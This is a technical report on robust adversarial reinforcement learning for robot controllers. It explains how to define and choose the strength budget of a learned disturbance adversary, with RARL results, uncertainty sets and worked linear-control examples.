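# Setting and Scheduling the Strength Budget of Learned Disturbance Adversaries

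## Training a controller against a learned disturbance adversary

Adversarial training is a way to make a robot's controller robust by having it practise against an opponent. The controller, called the protagonist, learns a task such as walking in a simulator. A second program, the disturbance adversary, learns alongside it to make the simulated robot fail by pushing it. When training ends, engineers discard the adversary and deploy the protagonist, which by then has met many of the worst pushes the adversary could find. Someone has to set the strength budget, which limits how hard the adversary may push. The protagonist gains little from practising against the adversary if the budget is too small, and becomes over-cautious or learns nothing if it is too large.

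### Policies, returns and the reality gap

Both programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. At each time step, the program receives the state, a list of numbers describing the robot, and picks an action. Its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is a neural network. Each action earns a reward, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many formulations multiply a reward $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

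The standard test problem Hopper is an example. The *Hopper* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. The policy reads 11 numbers and sets the torque at three hinges, for at most 1,000 steps. In the older Gym library, the reward consists mainly of a bonus of 1 for every step the hopper stays up and a further amount for forward progress, so a hopper that falls early loses both.

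Researchers train such policies in simulators because training on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. MuJoCo, the simulator used for Hopper, computes how linked bodies move and collide. Its simulated masses, friction and motors never exactly match those of a real robot. Because of this mismatch, called the reality gap, a policy that closely fits the simulated physics can fail on a real robot.

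One remedy is domain randomisation, in which a designer lists the uncertain quantities and varies them from episode to episode. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to list everything that might differ from the simulation, and proposed treating simulator errors as extra forces instead. For example, if friction is higher in reality than in simulation, the difference acts like an extra force opposing motion at the points of contact. They hypothesised that a policy that can withstand well-chosen forces should also withstand changed physics. However, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that an adversary that can only add to the protagonist's own actions can imitate only some changes in the physics, which may not include the ones that matter in use.

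### The game and its objective

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in their paper of the same name, is set up as a two-player game. At every time step $t$, both players observe the same state $s_t$. The protagonist draws an action $a^1_t$ from its policy $\mu$, and the adversary draws an action $a^2_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The simulator computes the next state from both actions. The protagonist then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum.

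The adversary can have powers that the protagonist lacks, such as pushing the robot from outside or suddenly changing its mass. Pinto and colleagues preferred this to giving both players the same powers, which they compared to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. A designer can choose the adversary's powers to target known weak points.

For a given pair of policies, the protagonist's expected return over an episode of $H$ steps is

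$$J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right],$$

and the protagonist's problem is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;J(\mu,\nu).$$

For each candidate protagonist, the inner optimization finds the adversary that hurts it most. The outer optimization then chooses the protagonist whose return against its own worst adversary is highest. At the exact solution, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. This condition is called a Nash equilibrium.

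The strength budget limits the actions the adversary can take. If each push is capped at $\varepsilon$, for instance, the minimum is only over adversary policies whose actions satisfy $\|a^2_t\|\le\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ gives the adversary more options without removing any, so the protagonist's best worst-case return cannot rise.

Such an equilibrium may not exist when each side has to commit to a single policy. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrated this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Against one fixed adversary, the robot knows which way the wind will blow in each state and leans into it. Without the adversary, the robot still leans and may fall over. This weakness comes from the adversary's predictability, so changing the limit on the wind's strength would not fix it.

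### The training loop

Solving the game exactly is intractable for a robot with continuous actions, so RARL approximates the solution by training the protagonist and the adversary in turn. On Hopper, the protagonist sets the three joint torques and the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot.

1. Give both policy networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act, and use the protagonist's actions and rewards to improve the protagonist. Do this $N_\mu$ times, with a new batch each time.
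3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new batches in the same way, and use the adversary's actions and its sign-flipped rewards to improve the adversary. Do this $N_\nu$ times.
4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) for the improvement step, which limits how far one update can move a policy. Both networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and training on Hopper ran for 500 iterations. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist would otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes.

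The pushes the adversary learned on Hopper were easy to interpret. While the hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the foot's grip. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushed an upright pole in the direction the cart was already travelling. The cart then had to speed up further to save the pole, at the risk of running out of bounds. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down. In both tasks, the timing and direction of a force mattered as well as its size.

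Training the players in turns does not guarantee that they settle near an equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle et al., 2023) cites earlier work in which RARL was unstable even on linear quadratic regulation, one of the simplest problems in control theory. The adversary can also learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026). Even if the force limit stays constant, the disturbances become much more dangerous as the adversary learns where to push, because an untrained adversary wastes most of its force on badly aimed pushes.

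### Force in place of a risk percentile

Pinto and colleagues arrived at the game from a more familiar measure of robustness. Suppose the true physics could be any of many versions, and a policy earns a return $\rho$ that depends on which one is real. A policy with a high average over all the versions might still fail badly in some of them. Conditional value at risk, a measure that looks only at the bad cases, is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$:

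$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\rho\mid\rho\le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right],$$

where $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the return that the policy falls short of in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha=0.1$ this is the average over the worst tenth. An earlier algorithm, EPOpt, found the bad cases by running the simulator with many values of mass and friction and training on the episodes with the lowest returns.

In RARL, the adversary searches for bad cases, and the force available to it takes the place of $\alpha$. With zero force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the force grows, training puts more weight on worse outcomes. But Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces heavily bias the sampled episodes and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task. For example, if every push knocks the hopper over,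 the episodes contain almost no successful hops to learn from.

The correspondence between force and percentile is only an analogy. Pinto and colleagues gave no formula for converting one into the other, so a designer who cares about the worst tenth of cases cannot work out the matching force. The two scales also differ at their mild ends, since $\alpha=1$ gives the average return over all versions of the physics, whereas zero force gives the return in one unmodified simulator. The analogy tells a designer that a stronger adversary means training for worse outcomes, but not how strong the adversary should be.

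### What RARL tested

Pinto and colleagues first reported results on five MuJoCo tasks, and the conference version of their paper added a sixth, a four-legged robot called Ant. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained with plain TRPO, without an adversary. The table gives the return of the best policy of each kind, tested without an adversary.

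| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Plain TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |
| Ant | all four feet | 5299 | 5482 |

These figures measure nominal performance, the return a policy earns with no adversary and unchanged physics. Adversarial training raised it by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, and lowered it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. The gains are notable because one might expect adversarial training to lower nominal performance. The best of 50 runs is weak evidence about a typical run, but RARL had a higher average return than the baseline on all four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plotted the average over all runs (HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper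 and Walker2D).

They then ran two harder tests. In the first, they trained a new adversary against each finished protagonist, and RARL's policies kept more of their return. In the second, they changed the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of its contacts, and RARL's policies did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

Later results were less uniform. Vinitsky and colleagues trained Hopper policies against a single adversary and tested them over a range of masses and frictions. These policies had an average return of 1,094, compared with 1,182 for policies trained without an adversary. On a second set of tests with harder friction changes, the policies trained against an adversary averaged 913 and the others 472. On HalfCheetah and Ant, training against a single adversary changed the average return by about 1% or less on the first set of tests.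 Their adversary added its output to the protagonist's torques, and they suspected that RARL had done better because Pinto and colleagues had chosen by hand where the forces acted. If so, RARL's success was partly due to where the forces acted and can't be attributed entirely to the size of the force limit.

Nominal performance can also suffer. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, found that training with strong perturbations clearly lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the unchanged simulator, while training with weak ones left it about the same. In most of their tests, the strong perturbations also gave better protection against changed physics, so some of the lost return may have been justified. A policy is over-conservative when it gives up return to guard against disturbances that are unlikely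 or impossible in use. Judging this requires knowing where the policy will be used as well as its return, since caution that is necessary on ice might be unnecessary on a warehouse floor.

### Where the force limits came from

Pinto and colleagues stressed the magnitude of the adversary's force, but neither version of their paper gives a force limit or a method for choosing one. They did state where the adversary pushed in each task and in how many dimensions. They selected TRPO's settings by grid search but described no such search for the force. They also did not show results for several limits on the same task, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether a weaker or stronger adversary would have worked better.

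The instructions for the released code include an inverted pendulum example in which Pinto sets the maximum adversary force with `update_adversary(6)`, without giving a unit or a reason for the 6. The example training command in the instructions specifies the task and a results folder, but no force limit.

Later researchers have mostly continued to set the limit by hand for each task. Reddi and colleagues set a separate cap for each task because higher forces made the protagonist's policy collapse. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), the maximum force also differs between environments and is limited in the most sensitive ones for the same reason. Such a cap shows roughly what the protagonist can survive in training, but it gives no information about the disturbances a real robot will meet, which the protagonist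 is being trained to handle.

Anyone who trains a controller this way has to decide whether the limit applies to single pushes, their total over an episode, or changes to the physics itself. They also have to choose the target budget, which is the limit at the end of training, and decide whether to impose it from the first episode or build up to it from a weaker adversary.

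## What a strength budget limits

A strength budget limits what the adversary may do. RARL's adversary pushes the robot from outside, so its budget limits force. Other adversaries alter the protagonist's motor commands, change the robot's mass or make unlucky outcomes more likely, so a limit in newtons doesn't apply to them. Budgets also differ in whether they limit each step separately or the total over an episode.

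### Limits that renew at every step

The simplest budget caps the adversary's action $a^2_t$ at each step. The designer can cap every component $a^2_{t,i}$ separately or cap the length of the whole vector:

$$\max_i |a^2_{t,i}|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|a^2_t\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (a^2_{t,i})^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10 N and the push has a horizontal and a vertical component. The cap on components allows 10 N in both directions at once, for a diagonal push of 14.1 N, while the cap on length limits the push to 10 N in any direction. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the cap on components for an adversary that adds its output to the motor commands.

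When a cap limits the force at each moment, an adversary gains nothing by using less than the cap allows, because it can't save unused force for later. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) derives the optimal disturbance in continuous time. Under a limit on amplitude, the disturbance jumps between its extremes, and under a limit on the length of the disturbance vector, it always has the maximum length.

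The adversary can also take a share of the control. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions, each with a single number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (written $\alpha$ in their paper). In the mixing version, the motors receive a blend of both players' actions at every step:

$$a_t=(1-\beta)\,a^1_t+\beta\,a^2_t.$$

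In the takeover version, the motors receive one player's action or the other's:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a^1_t & \text{with probability } 1-\beta,\\ a^2_t & \text{with probability } \beta.\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, mixing gives the adversary a tenth of every command, and takeover gives it full control on about one step in ten. Tessler and colleagues likened takeover to sudden pushes, and mixing to a constant force, such as the extra load when a robot is heavier than expected. They considered it a major advantage that the designer only has to choose one number, but acknowledged that the method can't handle every kind of disturbance.

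For an adversary that changes the physics, the budget can be a range for each physical quantity. If $\psi$ is a list of quantities such as mass and friction, the adversary must keep

$$\psi_{\min}\le\psi\le\psi_{\max}.$$

A designer might, for instance, let the torso's mass vary between 80% and 120% of its normal value.

A more abstract budget limits changes to the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. The unmodified model $\hat P$ is the nominal one. The adversary may replace it with any model $P$ in an uncertainty set, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes as

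$$\mathcal P=\{P : D(P_s,\hat P_s)\le\varepsilon_s \text{ for every state } s\}.$$

Here $P_s$ contains the transition probabilities out of state $s$, $D$ measures how far they are from the nominal ones, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the radius of the set at that state. One choice for $D$ is the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If a robot normally slips on 10% of its steps, an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2 lets the adversary raise this to 20%, since the chance of slipping rises by 0.1 and the chance of not slipping falls by 0.1.

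These forms overlap. Tessler and colleagues showed that a takeover probability implicitly defines an uncertainty set, because each possible adversary turns the nominal model into a different model.

### Limits that run down over an episode

A designer can instead give the adversary a total to spend. For forces, a natural total is the impulse, which is force multiplied by time. If each step lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the limit is

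$$\sum_t \|a^2_t\|\,\Delta t\le B.$$

With $B=1$ newton-second (N·s), the adversary could push with 10 N for a tenth of a second and then nothing more.

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, defined a total for an adversary that changes probabilities. It starts each episode with a budget $\eta_1=\eta$. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every possible next state $s$ by a factor $\delta_t(s)$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. No factor may exceed the remaining budget. Once the next state has occurred, its factor divides the budget:

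$$\delta_t(s)\le\eta_t,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}.$$

The product of the factors along the episode therefore never exceeds $\eta$. For example, an adversary with $\eta=25$ can make a bad outcome five times as likely. If that outcome occurs, the adversary has a budget of 5 left, enough for one more fivefold increase.

Unlike RARL's budget, this one has a conversion formula. Godbout and colleagues proved that, at the equilibrium of the game, the protagonist maximises its average return over the worst fraction $\alpha=1/\eta$ of episodes. A budget of 25 corresponds to the worst 4% and a budget of 100 to the worst 1%. However, the adversary can only change the odds of outcomes that were already possible. MuJoCo computes a single next state from each state and action, so this adversary would have nothing to alter on Hopper unless the designer added randomness.

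Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the protagonist walks to a goal past a pool of lava and makes a random move 10% of the time. The trained adversary intervened most at the start, next to the lava. With a larger budget, it also made random moves less likely than usual in the safe middle of the route. If an outcome occurs after the adversary has lowered its probability, that outcome's factor is below 1 and the remaining budget grows. The adversary could then use more of the budget near the goal, where the route runs close to the lava again.

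Another option is to count disturbances. In a model called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary may depart from the nominal transition model at most $k$ times in an episode:

$$\sum_t \mathbf 1\!\left[P^t(s_t)\neq\hat P(s_t)\right]\le k,$$

where $P^t$ is the model that the adversary uses at step $t$ and the bracket counts 1 whenever it differs from the nominal one. With $k=3$, a drone would face at most three gusts per flight.

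The designer can also penalise strong disturbances instead of limiting them. *Taming the Adversary* describes an earlier method by the same researchers that adds a quadratic penalty on the disturbance to the reward. In a simple version, the adversary minimises the expected total of $r_t+\lambda\|a^2_t\|^2$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a 10 N push for one step adds 1 to this total, so the push helps the adversary only if it lowers the protagonist's return by more than 1.

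### Why equal numbers differ in strength

Budgets with the same number can allow very different disturbances. The table shows this for a 10 kg robot whose controller acts 100 times a second during a ten-second episode. The last column gives the change in the robot's speed if nothing resists the push.

| Disturbance | Force | Duration | Impulse | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady push | 10 N | 10 s | 100 N·s | 10 m/s |
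| Brief push | 10 N | 0.1 s | 1 N·s | 0.1 m/s |
| Single blow | 100 N | 0.01 s | 1 N·s | 0.1 m/s |
| Faint steady push | 0.1 N | 10 s | 1 N·s | 0.1 m/s |

A 10 N cap on force allows the steady push but rules out the blow, and a 1 N·s limit on total impulse does the reverse. It is not obvious which is harder to withstand. The steady push has a hundred times the impulse, but the robot can lean into it as it would on a slope of about 6 degrees, while the blow is over before the controller can respond. A designer who wants to rule out both needs to limit both force and total impulse.

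The form of the cap also matters more when the adversary pushes in several places. RARL's adversary on HalfCheetah applies a two-component force to the torso and to each foot. If each of the six components is capped at 10 N, the three forces can add up to 42.4 N in one direction. If the 10 N cap applies instead to the length of the whole six-component vector, they can add up to only 17.3 N.

Limits on motor commands differ in a similar way. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 1 and the adversary's target is −1. An adversary that can add or subtract at most 0.1 reduces the command to 0.9. Mixing with $\beta=0.1$ reduces it to 0.8. Takeover with $\beta=0.1$ also gives an average of 0.8, but it leaves most commands unchanged and completely reverses about one in ten. When Tessler and colleagues trained Hopper policies with five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and tested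 them with changed masses, takeover worked best between 0.1 and 0.15. They found no clear pattern for mixing, so a good value of $\beta$ for one version may be a poor guide to the other.

For uncertainty sets, the strength of a given radius depends on the choice of $D$. In the example of the robot that slips on 10% of its steps, an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.2 let the adversary raise the slip rate to 20%. The same radius allows 30% if $D$ is the largest change in any one probability, and about 33% if $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. The $\ell_1$ distance also lets the adversary make an impossible outcome possible, which no finite Kullback–Leibler radius permits because the divergence becomes infinite.

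Even a single budget in fixed units has a greater effect in some states than in others. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the protagonist can recover from a strong disturbance because many nearby positions are equally good. On the bridge, the same disturbance can make crossing almost impossible, however long the protagonist trains.

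### Place, information, timing and rationality

The bridge shows that an adversary's power depends on where it acts, what it observes, how often it acts and how well it chooses, as well as on the magnitude of its disturbances.

Where a push is applied matters because a force has more turning effect further from a pivot. On a one-metre pole hinged at its base, a sideways push of 10 newtons has no turning effect at the hinge, 5 newton-metres halfway up and 10 newton-metres at the top. Pinto and colleagues fixed the points of attack in advance, so their adversary could learn when and in which direction to push but not where.

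Seeing the protagonist's action before choosing a disturbance helps an adversary most when that action is hard to predict. In *LiRA* (2024), Kobayashi trains a robot against an adversary whose disturbance must lie between $-d^{\max}$ and $d^{\max}$. He considered letting the adversary see the action first, but decided against it because the adversary could then easily interfere with the action, making its effect too strong. Suppose a robot has to shift its weight left or right, and a push topples it only if the push goes the same way. If the robot chooses at random, an adversary that can't see the choice topples it half the time, while one that can see it succeeds every time with the same force. Hiding the action makes less difference if the protagonist always does the same thing in the same state, because the adversary can learn to predict it.

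The effect of a budget also depends on what the protagonist knows. In Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, the protagonist knows how many disturbances the adversary has used, so it can stop taking precautions once none are left. Without this knowledge, it would have to stay cautious until the end.

Timing includes how often the adversary can change its action and how long each action lasts. With a takeover probability of 0.1 and a controller that acts 100 times a second, the adversary takes over about ten times a second for 0.01 seconds each. If the controller acts only 20 times a second, the adversary takes over about twice a second for 0.05 seconds each. It is in control for a tenth of the time in both cases, but with the slower controller it can drive a motor the wrong way for five times as long without interruption.

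Adversary rationality is how reliably the adversary picks its most damaging action. More training usually increases it, even when the budget stays the same. Tessler and colleagues normally updated the protagonist several times for each adversary update. When they reversed the ratio, the protagonist performed worse. They suggested that the better-trained adversary might have pushed the protagonist towards a poor solution more quickly. But the protagonist also received fewer updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rationality.

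### A random and an optimal adversary with the same cap

Suppose two adversaries can push the 10 kg robot left or right, and both use exactly 10 N at each of the 100 steps in a second. One tosses a coin to choose each direction. The other wants to drive the robot to the right as fast as possible, so it pushes right every time. If nothing resists, the optimal adversary changes the robot's speed by 1 m/s. The random adversary's pushes mostly cancel out, and the typical change is

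$$\frac{\sqrt{100}\times 10\ \text{N}\times 0.01\ \text{s}}{10\ \text{kg}}=0.1\ \text{m/s}.$$

The random adversary would need a cap of 100 N to have the same typical effect. Yet the two adversaries differ only in rationality. They have the same cap, push in the same place equally often, and use the same total impulse if pushes to the left and right both count as positive.

By the definitions above, both adversaries have the same strength budget. The budget sets the maximum harm an adversary could do, and the adversary's rationality determines how close it comes to that maximum. A claim that a policy can withstand 10 N pushes is therefore incomplete without a description of how the adversary chose them. Some researchers control rationality separately, for instance by starting with an adversary that often makes poor choices.

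*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tests each policy with no disturbance, with random noise added to its actions, and against a new adversary trained to defeat it. For the last test, the researchers froze the policy and trained adversaries from ten random starting points, because a single adversary might learn badly. RARL's policies coped relatively well with random noise. The paper's own method, which trains against a group of adversaries, did better against the learned adversaries, an advantage that testing with noise alone could have missed.

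### Rectangular uncertainty sets

When an adversary changes the physics, the designer also has to decide whether its changes must be consistent with one another. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices elsewhere. There are two common versions:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_s\quad(s\text{-rectangular}),\qquad \mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}\quad(sa\text{-rectangular}).$$

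The product means that the adversary can combine any allowed choice in one state with any allowed choice in another. In an $sa$-rectangular set, it can also make a separate choice for each action. Grand-Clément shows that this is equivalent to a game in which the adversary moves after seeing the protagonist's action. A convex $s$-rectangular set corresponds to a game in which both players move at once. Choosing between the two kinds of set is therefore partly a choice about what information the adversary has, like Kobayashi's decision to hide the action.

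Rectangular sets allow worst cases that no single machine could produce. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with an uncertain mass and rod length. A rectangular adversary can choose one mass and length at one moment and a completely different pair at the next. Similarly, it could make a hopper heavy at every takeoff and slippery at every landing. Each change might be realistic on its own, but a real hopper's mass doesn't vary with its gait.

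A small example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes shows what this freedom costs the protagonist. An episode lasts one step and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. An unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both states. In A, the protagonist's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, it can either take 0 for certain or gamble for an average of $2p-1$. If it gambles half the time in B, its expected return is

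$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever the value of $p$. A high $p$ hurts the protagonist in A but helps it in B. If the set is rectangular, the adversary can choose $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B. The most the protagonist can then guarantee is 0, by never gambling. The range for $p$ is the same in both cases.

The difference also appears in larger problems. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares the worst-case reward of one policy over two sets, one $s$-rectangular and one in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions. In three settings, the worst-case reward was 9% to 12% lower over the $s$-rectangular set (45.75 versus 50.26, 37.37 versus 41.74, and 31.51 versus 35.63).

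Researchers use rectangular sets largely because the worst case can then be found one state at a time, as in ordinary dynamic programming. For general sets, even computing the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds that the best policy for a general set may have to be randomized and depend on the whole history.

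One alternative is to describe the physics with a few parameters, such as mass and rod length, that apply in every state. This helps only if the parameters stay constant. Zouitine and colleagues point out that the main deep-learning methods of this kind still let the adversary choose new values at every step, and they propose limiting how fast the values can change.

A cap on force raises the same problem when the force represents an error in the simulator, as in RARL. A single error in mass produces forces that follow a consistent pattern, but an adversary with a cap on each push can imitate a heavier robot at one step and a lighter one at the next. Such changes are reasonable if the pushes represent gusts of wind, which can change direction quickly, but not if they represent a payload that the designer weighed incorrectly.

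## How large budgets cause caution, then failure

A larger strength budget can lower the protagonist's return in three ways. The protagonist may give up some nominal performance for protection against disturbances, and the designer must judge whether that protection is worth the lost performance. The disturbances may be so strong that no policy can do the task, in which case only a smaller budget or a more powerful robot will help. Or a good policy may exist but training fails to find it, because almost everything the protagonist tries ends equally badly and the returns don't indicate which changes would help. In that case, a different training method might be enough.

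These effects are hard to tell apart on a robot as complicated as Hopper because they all lower the return. They are easier to separate in systems small enough to solve by hand.

### A cap on each push

Suppose a single number $x$ measures how far a machine is from where it should be, such as the tilt of a pole. At each step,

$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 1,\qquad |w_t|\le W,$$

where $u_t$ is the protagonist's control, $w_t$ is the adversary's push and $W$ is the strength budget. The protagonist has to choose $u_t$ before it sees $w_t$. If neither player acts, the error grows by 10% per step.

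The protagonist's aim is to keep $x$ between $-X$ and $X$ forever. The hardest place to do this is at the edge. At $x=X$, the protagonist uses its full control, $u=-1$, and the adversary pushes outwards with $w=W$. The state stays inside only if

$$1.1X-1+W\le X,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X\le 10(1-W).$$

Without an adversary, the protagonist can hold any state up to 10. With $W=0.5$ it can hold states up to 5, and with $W=0.9$ only up to 1. Beyond this limit, the adversary can make the excess grow by 10% per step whatever the protagonist does. With $W=0.5$, for example, a machine that starts at 6 has an initial excess of 1. Control theorists call a set of states that a controller can hold in this way a controlled-invariant set. *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) gives a method for constructing such sets for nonlinear systems by treating control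 under bounded noise as a game.

There is also a limit on $W$. Even if the control cancels $1.1x$ exactly, the next state is $w$, which can be as large as $W$. The interval therefore has to reach at least $W$, which requires $W\le 10(1-W)$, or $W\le 1/1.1\approx 0.909$. Above that, the protagonist can't keep the state within any interval.

Near this limit, raising $W$ by about 2%, from 0.9 to 0.92, turns a task that the protagonist can do indefinitely into one that no policy can do. With $W=0.9$, the rule $u=-1.1x$ keeps a machine that starts at zero within 0.9 forever and never needs a control larger than 0.99. With $W=0.92$, the same rule would sometimes need a control of 1.012, which is more than the protagonist has. An adversary that always pushes away from zero can then drive the state past 10 in 47 steps, even against the best possible control. By that point, the protagonist could not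 recover even if the pushes stopped.

### A solvable task with no learning signal

At $W=0.9$ the task is solvable but leaves little room for error. To keep $x$ within 1, the control must be within 0.1 of $-1.1x$ at every step. Otherwise the adversary can push the state past 1 and then drive it arbitrarily far away.

Suppose an untrained protagonist picks its controls at random between −1 and 1, and earns a reward only if it keeps the machine within the interval for ten steps. Each control is accurate enough at most one time in ten, so against the best adversary the protagonist succeeds in at most one episode in 10 billion, and in practice it would never earn a reward. With $W=0.5$, a machine that starts at zero stays within 5 of zero for at least three steps whatever the protagonist does, so the protagonist has some time to try different controls.

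The missing signal depends on the reward and the protagonist's starting policy as well as on $W$. If the reward fell gradually with distance from zero, the protagonist could still learn at $W=0.9$ that some controls let $x$ move away from zero more slowly than others. A protagonist that started close to $u=-1.1x$ would also do much better than a random one.

Schott and colleagues also distinguish a lost learning signal from an unsolvable task, and warn that strong perturbations can trap the protagonist in a poor region of the state space. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary can then get far ahead in training even though a good controller exists.

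### A price on each push

The capped system shows when control fails, but not what caution costs before that point. To see the cost, consider a system with no caps:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t.$$

The protagonist pays $x_t^2+u_t^2$ at each step, for being away from zero and for using control. The adversary can push as hard as it likes, but pays $c\,w_t^2$. This is the penalty form of strength budget, and a lower price $c$ means a stronger adversary. The protagonist minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total

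$$\sum_t \left(x_t^2+u_t^2-c\,w_t^2\right).$$

To find the best control, suppose the total from state $x$ onwards is $Px^2$ when both players play perfectly. After the control, the state would be $y=x+u$ without a push. The adversary picks $w$ to maximise $P(y+w)^2-c\,w^2$. If $P<c$, its best push is $w=Py/(c-P)$, which makes the future total $My^2$ with

$$M=\frac{cP}{c-P}.$$

The protagonist then minimises $u^2+M(x+u)^2$. The answer is $u=-gx$ with $g=M/(1+M)$, and the minimum is $gx^2$. Adding the $x^2$ for the current step gives $P=1+g$, and substituting this into the formula for $M$ gives

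$$g(1+g)=\frac{c}{c-1}.$$

The number $g$, called the gain, is the share of the error that the protagonist tries to remove in one step.

Two costs measure the effect of a given gain $g$. The nominal cost is the total cost when the machine starts at $x=1$ and receives no pushes. Each step multiplies the state by $1-g$, so this cost is $(1+g^2)/(g(2-g))$. The worst-case cost is the largest total cost per unit of disturbance energy when the machine starts at zero, where the energy is the sum of $w_t^2$. The most damaging pattern is a long, steady push $w$. The state then settles at $w/g$, and the cost per unit of energy approaches $1+1/g^2$.

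| Price $c$ | Gain $g$ | Nominal cost from $x=1$ | Worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no adversary) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.250 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.739 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| 2 (the limit) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first gains in robustness raise the nominal cost very little. Training against an adversary with a price of 10 raises the nominal cost by 0.4% and lowers the worst-case cost by 10%. Lowering the price from 3 to 2 raises the nominal cost by 16% and lowers the worst-case cost by 19%. The trade-off worsens because the nominal cost is flat near its minimum, so small departures from the best nominal gain raise it very little and larger ones raise it disproportionately more.

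Whether any of these gains is over-conservative depends on the pushes the machine faces. A gain of 1 is a good choice for a machine that faces long, steady pushes. If the machine never meets such pushes, that gain makes the nominal cost 24% higher than the minimum for protection the machine doesn't need.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, proved bounds on this loss for linear systems of any size. They added random noise to the system and wrote the price as $\gamma^2$. Their upper and lower bounds on the extra nominal cost are both proportional to $1/\gamma^4$, or $1/c^2$ in this report's notation. In the example, doubling the price from 10 to 20 cuts the extra cost from 0.0070 to 0.0016, slightly more than a factor of four. The upper bound is small when the controls can easily steer the system in every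 direction, and the lower bound is large when disturbances build up strongly under the best nominal controller. A designer with a linear model can therefore estimate the extra nominal cost of robustness before training.

### The H-infinity limit

At a price of 2, the protagonist's gain is 1 and it cancels the whole error at every step, so the next state equals the last push. A push of size $w$ then adds $w^2$ to the protagonist's cost for the error and $w^2$ for the control that removes it. The adversary's penalty for the push is also $2w^2$, so its net reward is zero.

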